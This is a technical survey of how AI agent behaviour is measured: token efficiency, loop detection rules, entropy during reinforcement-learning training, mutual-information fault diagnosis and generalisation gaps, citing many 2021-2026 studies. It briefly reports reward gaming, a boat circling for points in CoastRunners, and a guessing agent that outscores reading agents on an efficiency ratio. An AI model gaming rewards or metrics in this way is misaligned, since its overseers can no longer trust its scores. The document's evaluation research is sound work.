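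Accuracy per thousand tokens is a much coarser measure. *SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside accuracy and token use for systems that answer questions about very long documents. On one benchmark, the paper's agent answered 78.7 percent of questions correctly using 29,700 tokens per question, a ratio of 2.63. Gemini-3-Pro, which read the whole document, reached 68.5 percent with 273,900 tokens, a ratio of 0.25. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 answered only 42.5 percent correctly, but its ratio of 0.42 was higher than Gemini-3-Pro's.

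An agent that guesses can score higher on this ratio than one that reads. As a check, Zhang and colleagues blocked their agent's access to the document, which forced it to guess. It answered 17.7 percent of questions correctly and used 27,400 tokens, or 0.65 percentage points per thousand tokens, more than twice Gemini-3-Pro's ratio. If it had guessed equally well after only 1,000 tokens, its ratio would have been 17.7, far above that of any system in the comparison.

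Marginal tool utility would detect the guesser, because none of its calls would have raised its chance of success. But the metric doesn't account for price, so a one-cent call and a ten-dollar call count the same. To find wasted effort, an evaluator needs to record each call's effect alongside the number of tokens it used.

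## How are wasteful loops detected?

Researchers detect wasteful loops by searching an agent's log for repeated steps. This is simpler than estimating information gain, because a program only has to compare lines of the log. If an agent repeats a call and gets the same result, it has probably learned nothing new. Detection rules differ mainly in whether the result must repeat as well as the action, and whether the repeats must be consecutive.

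### Four rules for the four logs

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a step as a repeat if the agent made the same call with the same arguments at any earlier point in the run and received the same result. If aₜ is the call at step t and oₜ is its result, step t is a repeat when

(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some i < t.

Their program ignores differences in spacing and argument order, but the results must match exactly. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeat.

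*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing language-model agents from their logs, compares states of the environment instead. A cycle is a path that leaves a state and returns to it without passing through any other state twice. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. Returning to a state once is not a fault, so *TIDE* counts a cycle only if the agent has just completed an identical one, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is the fraction of all actions that belong to these repeated cycles.

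Overlapping cycles make the loop ratio harder to calculate. The looping agent completes one cycle when it returns to A, and another when it returns to B one step later. If every overlapping cycle counts, its log contains eight repeated cycles of four actions each, and the loop ratio is 32/15, or 213 percent. Counting without overlaps gives 8/15, or 53 percent. The pseudocode in *TIDE*'s appendix gives zero. It requires each cycle to begin where the last one ended, but every overlapping cycle moves that end point forward by a step, so only repeats of a single action can pass the check. If the software follows the pseudocode, the published ratios leave out loops that run through several states.

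*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on joint tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries. It flags a run if the agent calls the same tool with identical arguments three or more times in a row, whatever the results. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) flags an action if the agent has already taken it at least twice in the same observed state.

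The table shows how many of the 15 steps each rule flags in the four example logs. The last rule gives only a yes or no for the whole run.

| Rule | Idle | Looping | Noise-watching | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call and result at any earlier step | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Same cycle twice running, without overlaps | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Same action in the same state, third time or later | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
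| Same call three times in a row | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three rules separate the idle and looping agents from the explorer, which none of the entropy measures did reliably. They miss the noise-watching agent because every picture it sees is new. But if the evaluator left the picture out of the state, *TIDE*'s rule would also flag that agent 14 times, because the agent never moves.

The rule that flags three identical calls in a row flags even the explorer, which moves right seven times. Its results also depend on how the designer words the commands. If the agents had to name their destination ("go to cell 2", "go to cell 3"), the rule would flag neither the explorer nor the looping agent. The rule suits tools whose calls carry detailed arguments, such as a command line, because an exact repeat is less likely to be progress there. On the cybersecurity tasks in the joint exercise,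 it flagged 12.4 percent of one unnamed model's runs and 28.9 percent of another's.

### What counts as the same?

Exact matching can miss an obvious loop if the repetitions differ in trivial ways. If a tool prints the time with each result, no two results match. A running score in the state causes the same problem, so exact matching would miss even the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners. Yu and colleagues therefore leave step counters and the growing history out of their state descriptions. For agents that operate a screen, *TIDE* compares screenshots with a neural network and treats two as the same if their similarity is above 0.999.

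Steps can also match when an agent is making progress. Suppose a document viewer answers every "next page" command with "OK" and displays the page elsewhere. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, almost every step would count as a repeat, even if the agent were reading steadily through a long document.

Language-model agents can repeat an idea in different words, which exact matching cannot detect. Seah and colleagues compared the written reasoning at consecutive steps using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. They called the reasoning stagnant if the similarity was above 75 percent, which happened in 55.3 percent of runs by the model that repeated its calls more often and 3.6 percent of runs by the other. In one example, the agent wrote twice in a row that it was giving up because the system did not respond. The measure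 would miss a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

A language-model judge can recognise repetition even when the wording changes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run. To avoid paying for endless resubmissions, they had a separate model end the run when it judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent in meaning. Seah and colleagues also had a model scan whole transcripts for repeated actions and for fixation on one approach. The model flagged both much more often on tasks that the agents usually failed.

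Ending a run at the first sign of a loop can lower an agent's success rate. When Chen and colleagues tried this with an exact-match detector, the rate fell from 25.1 to 21.7 percent, presumably because some looping runs would have recovered. A judge adds running costs and mistakes of its own, so it makes most sense where exact matching fails.

### Which agents loop?

*TIDE* measured loop ratios for 17 models on five kinds of task: rearranging stacks of blocks (BlocksWorld), Sudoku, crossing a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake), online shopping (WebShop) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The table shows some of these ratios as percentages of all actions.

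| Model | BlocksWorld | Sudoku | FrozenLake | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.0 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 28.5 | 34.3 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.0 | 4.2 | 37.7 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Phi-4 | 12.3 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 35.7 | 1.4 |
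| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The strongest models hardly looped at all. *TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family loop less. This was true of Qwen3 in three of the five columns, but the larger Qwen3 model looped slightly more in FrozenLake and ALFWorld. Reasoning before acting had no consistent effect. It reduced Phi-4's ratio in FrozenLake from 24.3 to 1.4 percent but raised it in WebShop from 2.6 to 35.7 percent. The models' action choices also tended to have lower entropy inside loops than outside them.

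An agent with a loop ratio near zero may still repeat itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than any model in the table, repeated at least one call in 21.3 percent of its runs. Their loop rate counts any run with at least one repeated call, so it can be high even when repeats make up a small share of all actions. Chen and colleagues also used different tasks.

### Loops after the software shortens the history

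Those tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many small tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0 percent of runs when it had its full history. On long tasks, the full history may not fit into a model's context, the text it can read at once, so the agent's software replaces older steps with a summary. The loop rate rose to 57.3 percent when the software did this at 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 percent at 2,048 tokens.

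To find out why, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 moments at which the software had already summarised part of the history. At each one, they had the model choose its next action eight times with the record of its latest call and eight times with that record deleted. The model repeated the call in 3.3 percent of choices with the record and 48.8 percent without it, so the record clearly helps it avoid an immediate repeat.

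However, missing records do not explain all the loops, because the model often failed to use a record it had. In 25.2 percent of runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained verbatim. In another 32.1 percent, it repeated only calls that the software had already summarised. Adding an explicit list of past calls to the summary barely helped, with loop rates between 52.0 and 62.7 percent for different versions.

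The effect of summaries varies between models. On the tasks long enough to trigger them, summaries raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate from 33.1 to 61.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44 percent of runs with or without them.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Discouraging cycles is an old idea in reinforcement learning. A classical agent might receive a novelty bonus of 1/√N for each observation, where N is the number of times it has met that observation in the episode, so the bonus shrinks with each repeat. In the example logs, the looping agent would collect 11.1 points and the exploring agent 13.7. But the exploring agent also receives a smaller bonus when it retraces its steps, which it may have a good reason to do.

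Chen and colleagues tried penalizing repeated calls directly during training, which reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3 to 15.0 percent. Their main method, DeLoop, also shows the model an example of what to do instead. Each training example pairs two actions from the same run. The rejected action is a repeat, and the preferred action is the first later one that is neither a repeat nor the same call as the rejected action. Both actions use the history up to just before the repeat as context.

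For example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and found one at row 3, column 0, but did not mark it as visited, so it got the same result when it later ran the search twice more. It eventually marked the server. The resulting pair trains the model to mark the server at the point where it had previously searched again. Such pairs can be built without knowing whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6 percent of them came from failed runs.

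The training method is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ the rejected one. π gives their probabilities under the model in training, and π₀ gives them under a frozen copy of the original. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change in probability affects the loss. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one under the model in training.

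Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on pairs from their own runs. All the results below are with summaries.

| Model | Loop rate | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

The reduction is only partly due to shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to repeat a step. Among Qwen3-8B's steps between positions 5 and 9, the share of repeats still fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent.

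The small model seems to have learned to stop more than to recover. Chen and colleagues took 250 moments at which the untrained agent had repeated a call, and had each model choose one action at each moment. Training reduced the share of repeats from 15.6 to 6.0 percent. The share of choices that matched the preferred action barely changed, from 20.8 to 19.2 percent. The share of final answers rose from 3.6 to 24.0 percent.

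Stopping early often did not lower the success rate. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1 percent of its runs on those tasks, taking an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent solved the same share in 13.0. But a higher learning rate produced an agent that stopped after 1.6 steps on average. Its loop rate was only 0.7 percent, but its success rate fell to 19.3 percent.

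Chen and colleagues show with a simple proof that a low loop rate can mean inactivity. Suppose every action after the first summary has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. An agent that averages at most ε repeats per task can then average at most ε/δ actions after that summary. If δ is ¼ and ε is ½, the limit is two actions. The agent can take more actions without repeating more only if it gets better at telling new actions from old ones. Reports of a loop rate should therefore include the number of steps and the success rate.

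### When repetition is useful

An unchanged result can be informative. An agent may read a thermometer ten times and get 20 degrees each time. Chen and colleagues' rule would flag the last nine readings, though each confirms that the room has not cooled. If the agent tried to reach a busy server and succeeded only on the third attempt, the rule would also flag the second. An evaluator can exempt such calls, but has to know which tools report on something that changes by itself.

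Backtracking is easier to recognise from states. Suppose an agent searches three rooms off a hall, returning to the hall after each of the first two. If the command "go to hall" always produces the same description, Chen and colleagues' rule flags the second return, but *TIDE*'s rule flags nothing because the two round trips pass through different rooms.

Chen and colleagues count a repeated call as a loop only if it returns the same result. In the untrained Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, 24.9 percent of steps were repeated calls with the same result and 10.6 percent were repeated calls with a new one. Training reduced these shares to 2.5 and 5.8 percent, removing most of the wasted calls but also nearly half of the informative ones.

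A separate test found the same side effect. It used 80 points where repeating a call was reasonable because the call had already returned different results. The untrained model repeated the call in 51.7 percent of its choices, and the trained model did so in 36.1 percent.

### Do loops cause failure or mark it?

Chen and colleagues found that runs with a loop fail more often than runs without one. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, the average failure rates were 59.5 and 33.4 percent, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they were 47.6 and 11.7 percent. The gap could arise even if loops did no harm, since hard tasks fail more often and also take longer, which gives the agent more time to repeat something.

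Their comparison of different kinds of repetition supports this doubt. With the full history available, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs with an exact loop as in runs without one, and 2.00 times as high in runs where a repeated call brought a new result. If wasted calls were the main cause of failure, repeats that brought new results should not have been more strongly associated with failure than exact loops. Near-duplicate calls, such as a search with slightly different arguments, were more common in successful runs.

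Preventing loops is a better test of whether they cause failure than counting them. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused to run any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs in which the agent executed a loop fell from 57.3 to 5.7 percent, about as low as after training, but the success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.3 percent. The test is imperfect because the agent kept proposing calls it had already run, in 71.3 percent of tasks with the blocker and 69.8 percent without it. The blocker left the agent stuck and also blocked useful repeats.

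The training experiments show that success and looping can change independently. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on pairs from the smaller model's runs, its loop rate fell to 9.3 percent, lower than with its own pairs, but its success rate was 44.3 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 45.1. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, it still looped in 55.3 percent of CodeGym runs, yet its success rate rose to 31.3 percent. The gains in the larger models may therefore come partly from something other than fewer loops.

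Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. In the joint exercise, the model that repeated itself more often also solved more tasks. On Intercode, the easier of two sets of hacking challenges, its success rate was 67.5 percent, against 56.5 percent for the other model. On the harder set, Cybench, it usually ran out of tokens when it failed. But Seah and colleagues found that doubling its token allowance barely improved its success rate, so saving the tokens it used on repetition would not have helped it solve many more tasks.

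Qwen3-4B looped more in Sudoku when it reasoned first, yet it solved 55 percent of the puzzles instead of 29. This is less surprising given that *TIDE* pools actions across puzzles. If an agent solves eight puzzles in five steps each and spends 30 steps repeating one useless action on each of two others, its success rate is 80 percent, but 58 of its 100 actions are in loops.

Some loops are symptoms of a particular weakness. *TIDE* examined existing logs from agents that operate a desktop computer and found that, for most agents, about half of the looping actions were clicks. It attributes these repeated clicks to difficulty in finding the right point on the screen. Forbidding an agent to click twice in the same place would not help it find the right one.

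Yu and colleagues' study of Jev provides the clearest evidence that loops can also cause failure. Jev is a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. The researchers tested it on household tasks from ALFWorld, navigation tasks from MapReader and a text-based cooking game, with up to 100 actions per run.

| Tasks | Failures in runs with repetition | Failures in runs without repetition |
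|---|---|---|
| Household | 30 of 44 | 0 of 90 |
| Navigation | 61 of 64 | 0 of 36 |
| Cooking | 44 of 51 | 2 of 49 |

Some of the association between repetition and failure results from the test's design. A run that neither succeeds nor ends early continues for 100 actions, and in a small environment it can hardly avoid repeating some of them. Repetition can warn of failure but doesn't establish it, since 14 of the 44 household-task runs with repetition still succeeded.

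Yu and colleagues then used software to replace Jev's action with its next-best choice whenever Jev was about to take the same action for the third time in the same state. Success rose from 77.6 to 88.8 percent on the household tasks, from 39 to 62 percent on navigation and from 54 to 66 percent on cooking. Breaking the loop was enough to make some runs succeed, unlike in CodeGym, where the blocker left the model to find an alternative instead of supplying one.

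Success rose further, to 94.8, 97 and 83 percent, when a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over for up to two actions at a time. On the navigation tasks, choosing the next-best action reduced repeats beyond the permitted two from 5,462 to 42, while 282 remained with the language model's help. The agent still solved far more tasks with the language model, because it needed a better plan as well as less repetition.

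The repeats were nevertheless a good signal for when to help. In another navigation test, a different language model, GLM-5.3, made about the same number of moves either after repeats or at random moments. The success rate was 99 percent with moves after repeats and 74 percent with moves at random moments. The comparison is slightly biased towards the loop signal, because the model could make two moves in a row after a repeat but only one at a random moment.

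In the cooking game, breaking loops sometimes made things worse. Taking the next-best action reduced the number of runs that reached the 100-action limit from 43 to 21, but the number of games lost through an irreversible mistake rose from 3 to 13. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it controlled every move, and 83 when it took over only after Jev repeated itself. Jev lost the other 17 through irreversible mistakes. Destroying a necessary ingredient loses the game the first time it happens, so there is no repetition to detect.

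## What do the agent's own choices reveal?

An agent's choices show how certain it was of each action and how much its actions depend on its situation. Loop detectors use only the actions the agent took, but the probabilities it assigned to actions also show what else it might have done. An agent that gives a 99 percent probability to repeating a failing command will probably repeat it, while one that gives it 40 percent may soon try something else.

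### Policy entropy and action entropy

Policy entropy measures how spread out the agent's probabilities over its next action are. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the policy entropy in that state is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s),

and researchers usually report the average over many steps. Action entropy applies the same formula to the shares of the different actions in the log. Anyone with a log can calculate it, whereas policy entropy requires the agent's probabilities.

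Policy entropy and action entropy can differ widely. Suppose a robot follows a fixed route that requires each of four actions equally often. At every step it gives the correct action a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent. Its policy entropy is only 0.24 bits, but over a long run its action entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. For a robot that chose uniformly at random, both would be 2 bits.

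For language models, researchers usually calculate policy entropy for each token (a word or part of a word) and average it over the text. This average reflects the model's choice of wording as well as its choice of action. A model that always runs the same search may explain its decision differently each time, so its token entropy can stay well above zero even though its action never changes.

### Entropy collapse

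Reinforcement learning tends to lower policy entropy. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which training raises the probability of whatever succeeded, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and concentrates further on its old ones. Under GRPO, learning can then stop, because when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, each has an advantage of zero.

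Verma recorded such a collapse while training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer questions with a search tool. The model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token over 250 training steps. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.188 nats if their probabilities are about 95 and 5 percent, and 0.070 nats if they are about 99 and 1 percent. Only the endpoints are logged values, so the shape of the decline is unknown. The run did not crash, and Verma warns that the reward in such a run can look acceptable after the model has stopped improving.

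Verma tried rewarding the model for staying uncertain but found no bonus that worked throughout training. A small bonus failed to prevent the collapse, and a large one raised entropy until the text became incoherent. Another method, Clip-Higher, only delayed the collapse. It raises the limit on how much a token's probability can grow in one update, which helps unlikely tokens that led to success.

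The method that worked best, Clip-Cov, gives each token the score

(p − p̄)(A − Ā),

where p is the token's probability, A is its advantage (how much better than the group its attempt did), and the bars mark averages. The score is high when the model was already confident in a token and the attempt went well, which is where an update narrows the choice most. Clip-Cov leaves the highest-scoring 0.02 percent of tokens out of the update. With it, entropy swung up and down before settling at around 0.73 nats, then declined slowly towards 0.64 by step 750.

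That slow decline did not visibly harm accuracy, which rose between steps 500 and 750 by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. This is weak evidence because the sets seem to have had 36 questions each, so the gains amount to three more correct answers on the first set and two on the second.

No fixed level of entropy marks a collapse. The run that collapsed started at 0.188 nats, far below the range in which the later run did well. But Verma found other runs that learned productively at low entropy, and one of Wang's healthy runs also had low entropy.

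Changes in an agent's behaviour can give an earlier warning of failure than the reward does. In a series of failed runs, Verma saw the number of turns per episode jump about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at one and a half times the usual number of turns, a threshold calibrated only on those runs.

### Entropy surges

Entropy can also rise sharply without any bonus for uncertainty. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on household tasks, online shopping and question answering with a search tool. Entropy often fell, surged and fell again, sometimes repeatedly in the same run. But in single-turn problems such as mathematics, it typically falls early and stays low.

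Li and colleagues divide the cycle into three phases:

- Descent. The model learns to write valid tool calls, so probability moves from many malformed outputs to a smaller set of valid ones.
- Eruption. Valid outputs become less likely and entropy rises, often while the reward stalls or drops.
- Subsidence. The model now produces more varied attempts, and training concentrates on the successful ones. As these become more alike, the conditions for another eruption return.

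The proposed cause is that the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts are similar, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely can make a successful one less likely too. Suppose a group contains one of each. Reinforcing the successful attempt raises its log-probability by 1 and, because the two are similar, the failed attempt's by 1.5. Discouraging the failed attempt lowers its own log-probability by 4 and the successful attempt's by 1.5. The successful attempt ends up 0.5 lower and the failed one 2.5 lower, and the probability they lost goes to other outputs. If the two updates were equally strong, the successful attempt could not lose probability in this example, however similar the attempts were.

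Whether entropy then rises depends on which outputs lose probability. Li and colleagues show that

dH/dt = −Cov(log π(y), d log π(y)/dt),

where π(y) is the probability of an output y. Entropy therefore rises when outputs that were already likely tend to become less so. In their runs, the probability of valid attempts did fall after the first phase.

They also compared one run immediately before and after an eruption. Failed attempts interfered more strongly with the rest of the group than successful ones did before the eruption, but this pattern had weakened afterwards. The timing fits the explanation, but a single comparison cannot rule out another cause. The cycle is not universal either. Verma's search agent also worked over several turns, and its entropy collapsed without a reported surge, though a longer run might have had one.

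Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each of several points in training and found that during eruptions the agent repeated more sentences and referred more often to product features that were not on the web page. Some of this persisted after entropy had fallen again, so a return to normal entropy doesn't show that the agent has recovered. An attempt full of repeated sentences can still end with the right purchase, and training then reinforces the repetition along with the success.

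The proposed remedy, SEAL, trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal representations whether a token came from a successful attempt. Adding the classifier's error to the training loss pushes the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently. SEAL made the surges smaller and reduced repetition, but its effect on success varied. The table shows averages over three runs with GRPO.

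| Model and task | Success without SEAL | Success with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, household | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, shopping | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, household | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, shopping | 77.0% | 77.7% |

The two Qwen gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which collapsed to zero success on the shopping task without SEAL and reached 79.7 percent with it.

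### Low entropy in loops, high entropy in failures

Within a single run, too, unusually low or high entropy can be a sign of trouble. *TIDE* attributes the low entropy of action choices inside loops to overconfidence. This interpretation makes sense if the entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities. Entropy calculated from the actions taken would be zero whenever an agent repeated a single action, even if the agent had nearly chosen another each time.

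An older navigation study found the opposite pattern. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to find objects such as chairs in unfamiliar homes. They calculated the entropy of the actions in every ten-step window and averaged the values within each of 300 episodes. Failed episodes tended to have higher action entropy than successful ones.

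The two results are compatible because repetition means different things in the two settings. A robot that crosses a room by moving forward ten times has an action entropy of zero, while one that alternates between turning left and right has an action entropy of 1 bit but goes nowhere. In Sudoku, entering the same number in the same cell ten times also has zero entropy but achieves nothing. *TIDE* also compared looping steps with other steps, while Ye and colleagues compared whole episodes, whose failures had many causes, including collisions with debris and stopping too early.

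The navigation agents received perfect labels for the objects in view during training. One version could tilt its camera and learned to spend most of its steps looking at the floor, although looking ahead would have shown it more distant objects. Ye and colleagues suggest that the simpler view helped keep its memory stable. This resembles dark-room seeking, except that the agent kept moving and often found its goal. When a second network supplied the labels, which flickered and were often wrong, the agent repeatedly turned back and forth, and its success rate fell from 58 to about 31 percent.

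Poor labels also weakened action entropy as a warning sign. In a version of the agent retrained solely to reach the goal, poor labels raised action entropy in successful episodes and lowered it in failed ones, so the two became harder to tell apart. An evaluator therefore needs successful runs on the same task, with the same sensors, to know what level of entropy is normal.

### Mutual information between states and actions

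Empowerment uses the mutual information between an action and what follows it. The same measure can show how much the action depends on the state:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where H(A) is the action entropy and H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. If the policy depends only on the state, H(A | S) is the average policy entropy. The robot on the fixed route therefore has 2 − 0.24 = 1.76 bits of mutual information, and the robot that chooses at random has none.

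A high value means the agent responds consistently to its state, but the response may be useless. An agent that paces between two cells, always moving right from one and left from the other, scores 1 bit. The exploring agent in the four example logs scores only 0.35 bits, because it took two different actions in most of its cells.

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) tracked this quantity while a simulated robot arm learned to reach a target. They sorted the arm's distance and direction from the target into 1,000 possible states and its movements into 343 possible actions, then counted the combinations of states and actions over 200,000 steps. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

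| Quantity, in bits | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 3.39 | 4.44 |
| Action entropy | 8.37 | 6.68 |
| Mutual information between state and action | 0.84 | 2.83 |
| Uncertainty about the action, given the state | 7.53 | 3.85 |

The arm's actions came to depend much more on its position, even though it visited a wider variety of states. Reid and colleagues describe the final policy as nearly deterministic, but 3.85 bits is the uncertainty of a choice among about 14 equally likely actions. Some of that uncertainty may come from the coarse states and the cumulative counts, which mixed early exploration with the final policy.

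The starting value is probably too high because it was estimated from only 5,000 steps. Entropy estimated from counts tends to be too low, especially for state-action pairs because there are so many of them, and this inflates the estimate of mutual information. The error shrinks as data accumulate, so it cannot explain the rise and may even hide part of it.

Mutual information was not an early sign of learning. The average episode shrank from about 450 steps to 10 in the first 25,000 training steps, but most of the rise in mutual information came later. Calculating mutual information from cumulative counts would delay its rise in any case.

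### Telling sensor faults from action faults

Reid and colleagues then froze the trained policy and ran it for another 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they began adding random noise either to its observations, to imitate a faulty sensor, or to its actions, to imitate a faulty motor. They recalculated the information measures over the latest 2,000 steps. The table shows the changes in bits for noise with a variance of 0.1.

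| Mutual information between | Sensor noise | Action noise |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | −0.058 | +0.003 |
| Action and next state | −0.668 | −0.177 |
| State and action together, and next state | −0.589 | −0.119 |
| State and next state | −1.83 | −0.80 |

Under sensor noise, the link between state and action dropped by only 0.058 bits, though Reid and colleagues describe the drop as pronounced. With 2,000 steps in each window, estimation error could easily account for a change that small. The links to the next state separated the two faults much more clearly.

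A plausible reason is that the agent acts on the noisy reading even when it is wrong, so the link between state and action survives if the log records that reading. But consecutive readings have separate random errors, so one predicts the next less well. If the log recorded the arm's true position instead, the link between state and action would probably weaken too.

The size of a drop also depends on how severe the fault is. When Reid and colleagues increased the variance of the action noise to 1.0, the mutual information between state and next state fell by 1.32 bits instead of 0.80, much closer to the 1.83 bits for sensor noise. They tested only one level of sensor noise, so a milder sensor fault might cause the same drop as a severe motor fault.

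The experiment supports using several information measures together to look for faults, but it does not support the claim that they can locate a fault precisely. It covers one simulated reaching task, with detailed results from one of four training runs and no statistical comparison between runs. A stronger test would vary the severity of both faults, repeat the measurements across runs and tasks, and check whether a rule chosen using some of the data identifies the faults in the rest.

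## Does the behaviour carry over to new environments?

A transfer test runs a trained agent in environments or tasks that it did not encounter in training. An agent that has memorised the position of a safe corner, or the route of one rewarding circuit, usually fails such a test because that knowledge is useless once the layout changes. An agent that does nothing can carry that behaviour over unchanged, because doing nothing is just as easy in a new environment.

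### What counts as new?

The training distribution is the range of situations that training can produce and how often it produces each one. A situation is out-of-distribution if training never or almost never produces it. If a delivery robot learns in randomly furnished flats, another such flat is new but still in distribution, while a flat with a staircase is out-of-distribution. The generalisation gap is the agent's average return on its training levels minus its average return on unseen levels.

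In a zero-shot test, the agent's network stays fixed after training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tested their agents this way in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and contrast it with an earlier benchmark based on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which allowed a million steps of further training at test time. That kind of test measures how quickly an agent adapts to something new, but with enough extra training, an agent that had memorised its old levels could memorise the new ones too.

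Researchers can make the environment new in several ways:

- Held-out levels from the same generator. A program creates levels from numbers, and the agent trains on some numbers and is tested on others. This exposes an agent that memorised individual levels, but not one that relies on something all the levels share.
- New combinations of familiar parts. The tester separates features that always occurred together in training, such as a coin and the end of a level. The result shows which feature the agent relied on, but only for the combinations that someone thought to try.
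- New tasks. Success is strong evidence of a general skill. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have had a chance to learn the commands or facts that the new task requires.

### How many levels does it take?

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a simple platform game, for their study. The character starts on the left, has to avoid obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, on either a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by the better of their two main network designs, averaged over five runs.

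| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved when unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The training score alone would not have revealed the memorisation, because it hardly changes from row to row. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2 percent of those levels but only 87.5 percent of unseen ones.

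*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to sixteen games, called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In one experiment, agents trained on the same sequence of levels in every episode, much as in ordinary Atari training. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

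Memorisation can also be measured inside the network. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used the mutual information I(Z; L) between the features Z that the network extracts and the identity L of the training level. They illustrate the danger with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It might recognise a level because there are three parts on the line, then reject the triangle because the triangle was defective in that level. For n training levels and expected returns that span a range of at most D, their theorem states that

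gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / n).

They conclude that an agent with zero level information has no gap, but this can't be true in general. With only one training level, there is nothing to identify, so the information is zero, yet an agent that has learned always to turn right there will fail wherever the goal is on the left. A low value therefore doesn't rule out a gap, though a high value is a reasonable warning of memorisation.

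### A gap needs a baseline

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, revisited eight of the Procgen games and added an agent that acts at random. Keshari trained the learning agents on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others. In Heist, which gives 10 points for a completed level and nothing otherwise, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 points on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels they averaged 3.00 and random play averaged 3.15, so their training gave them no measurable advantage on new levels.

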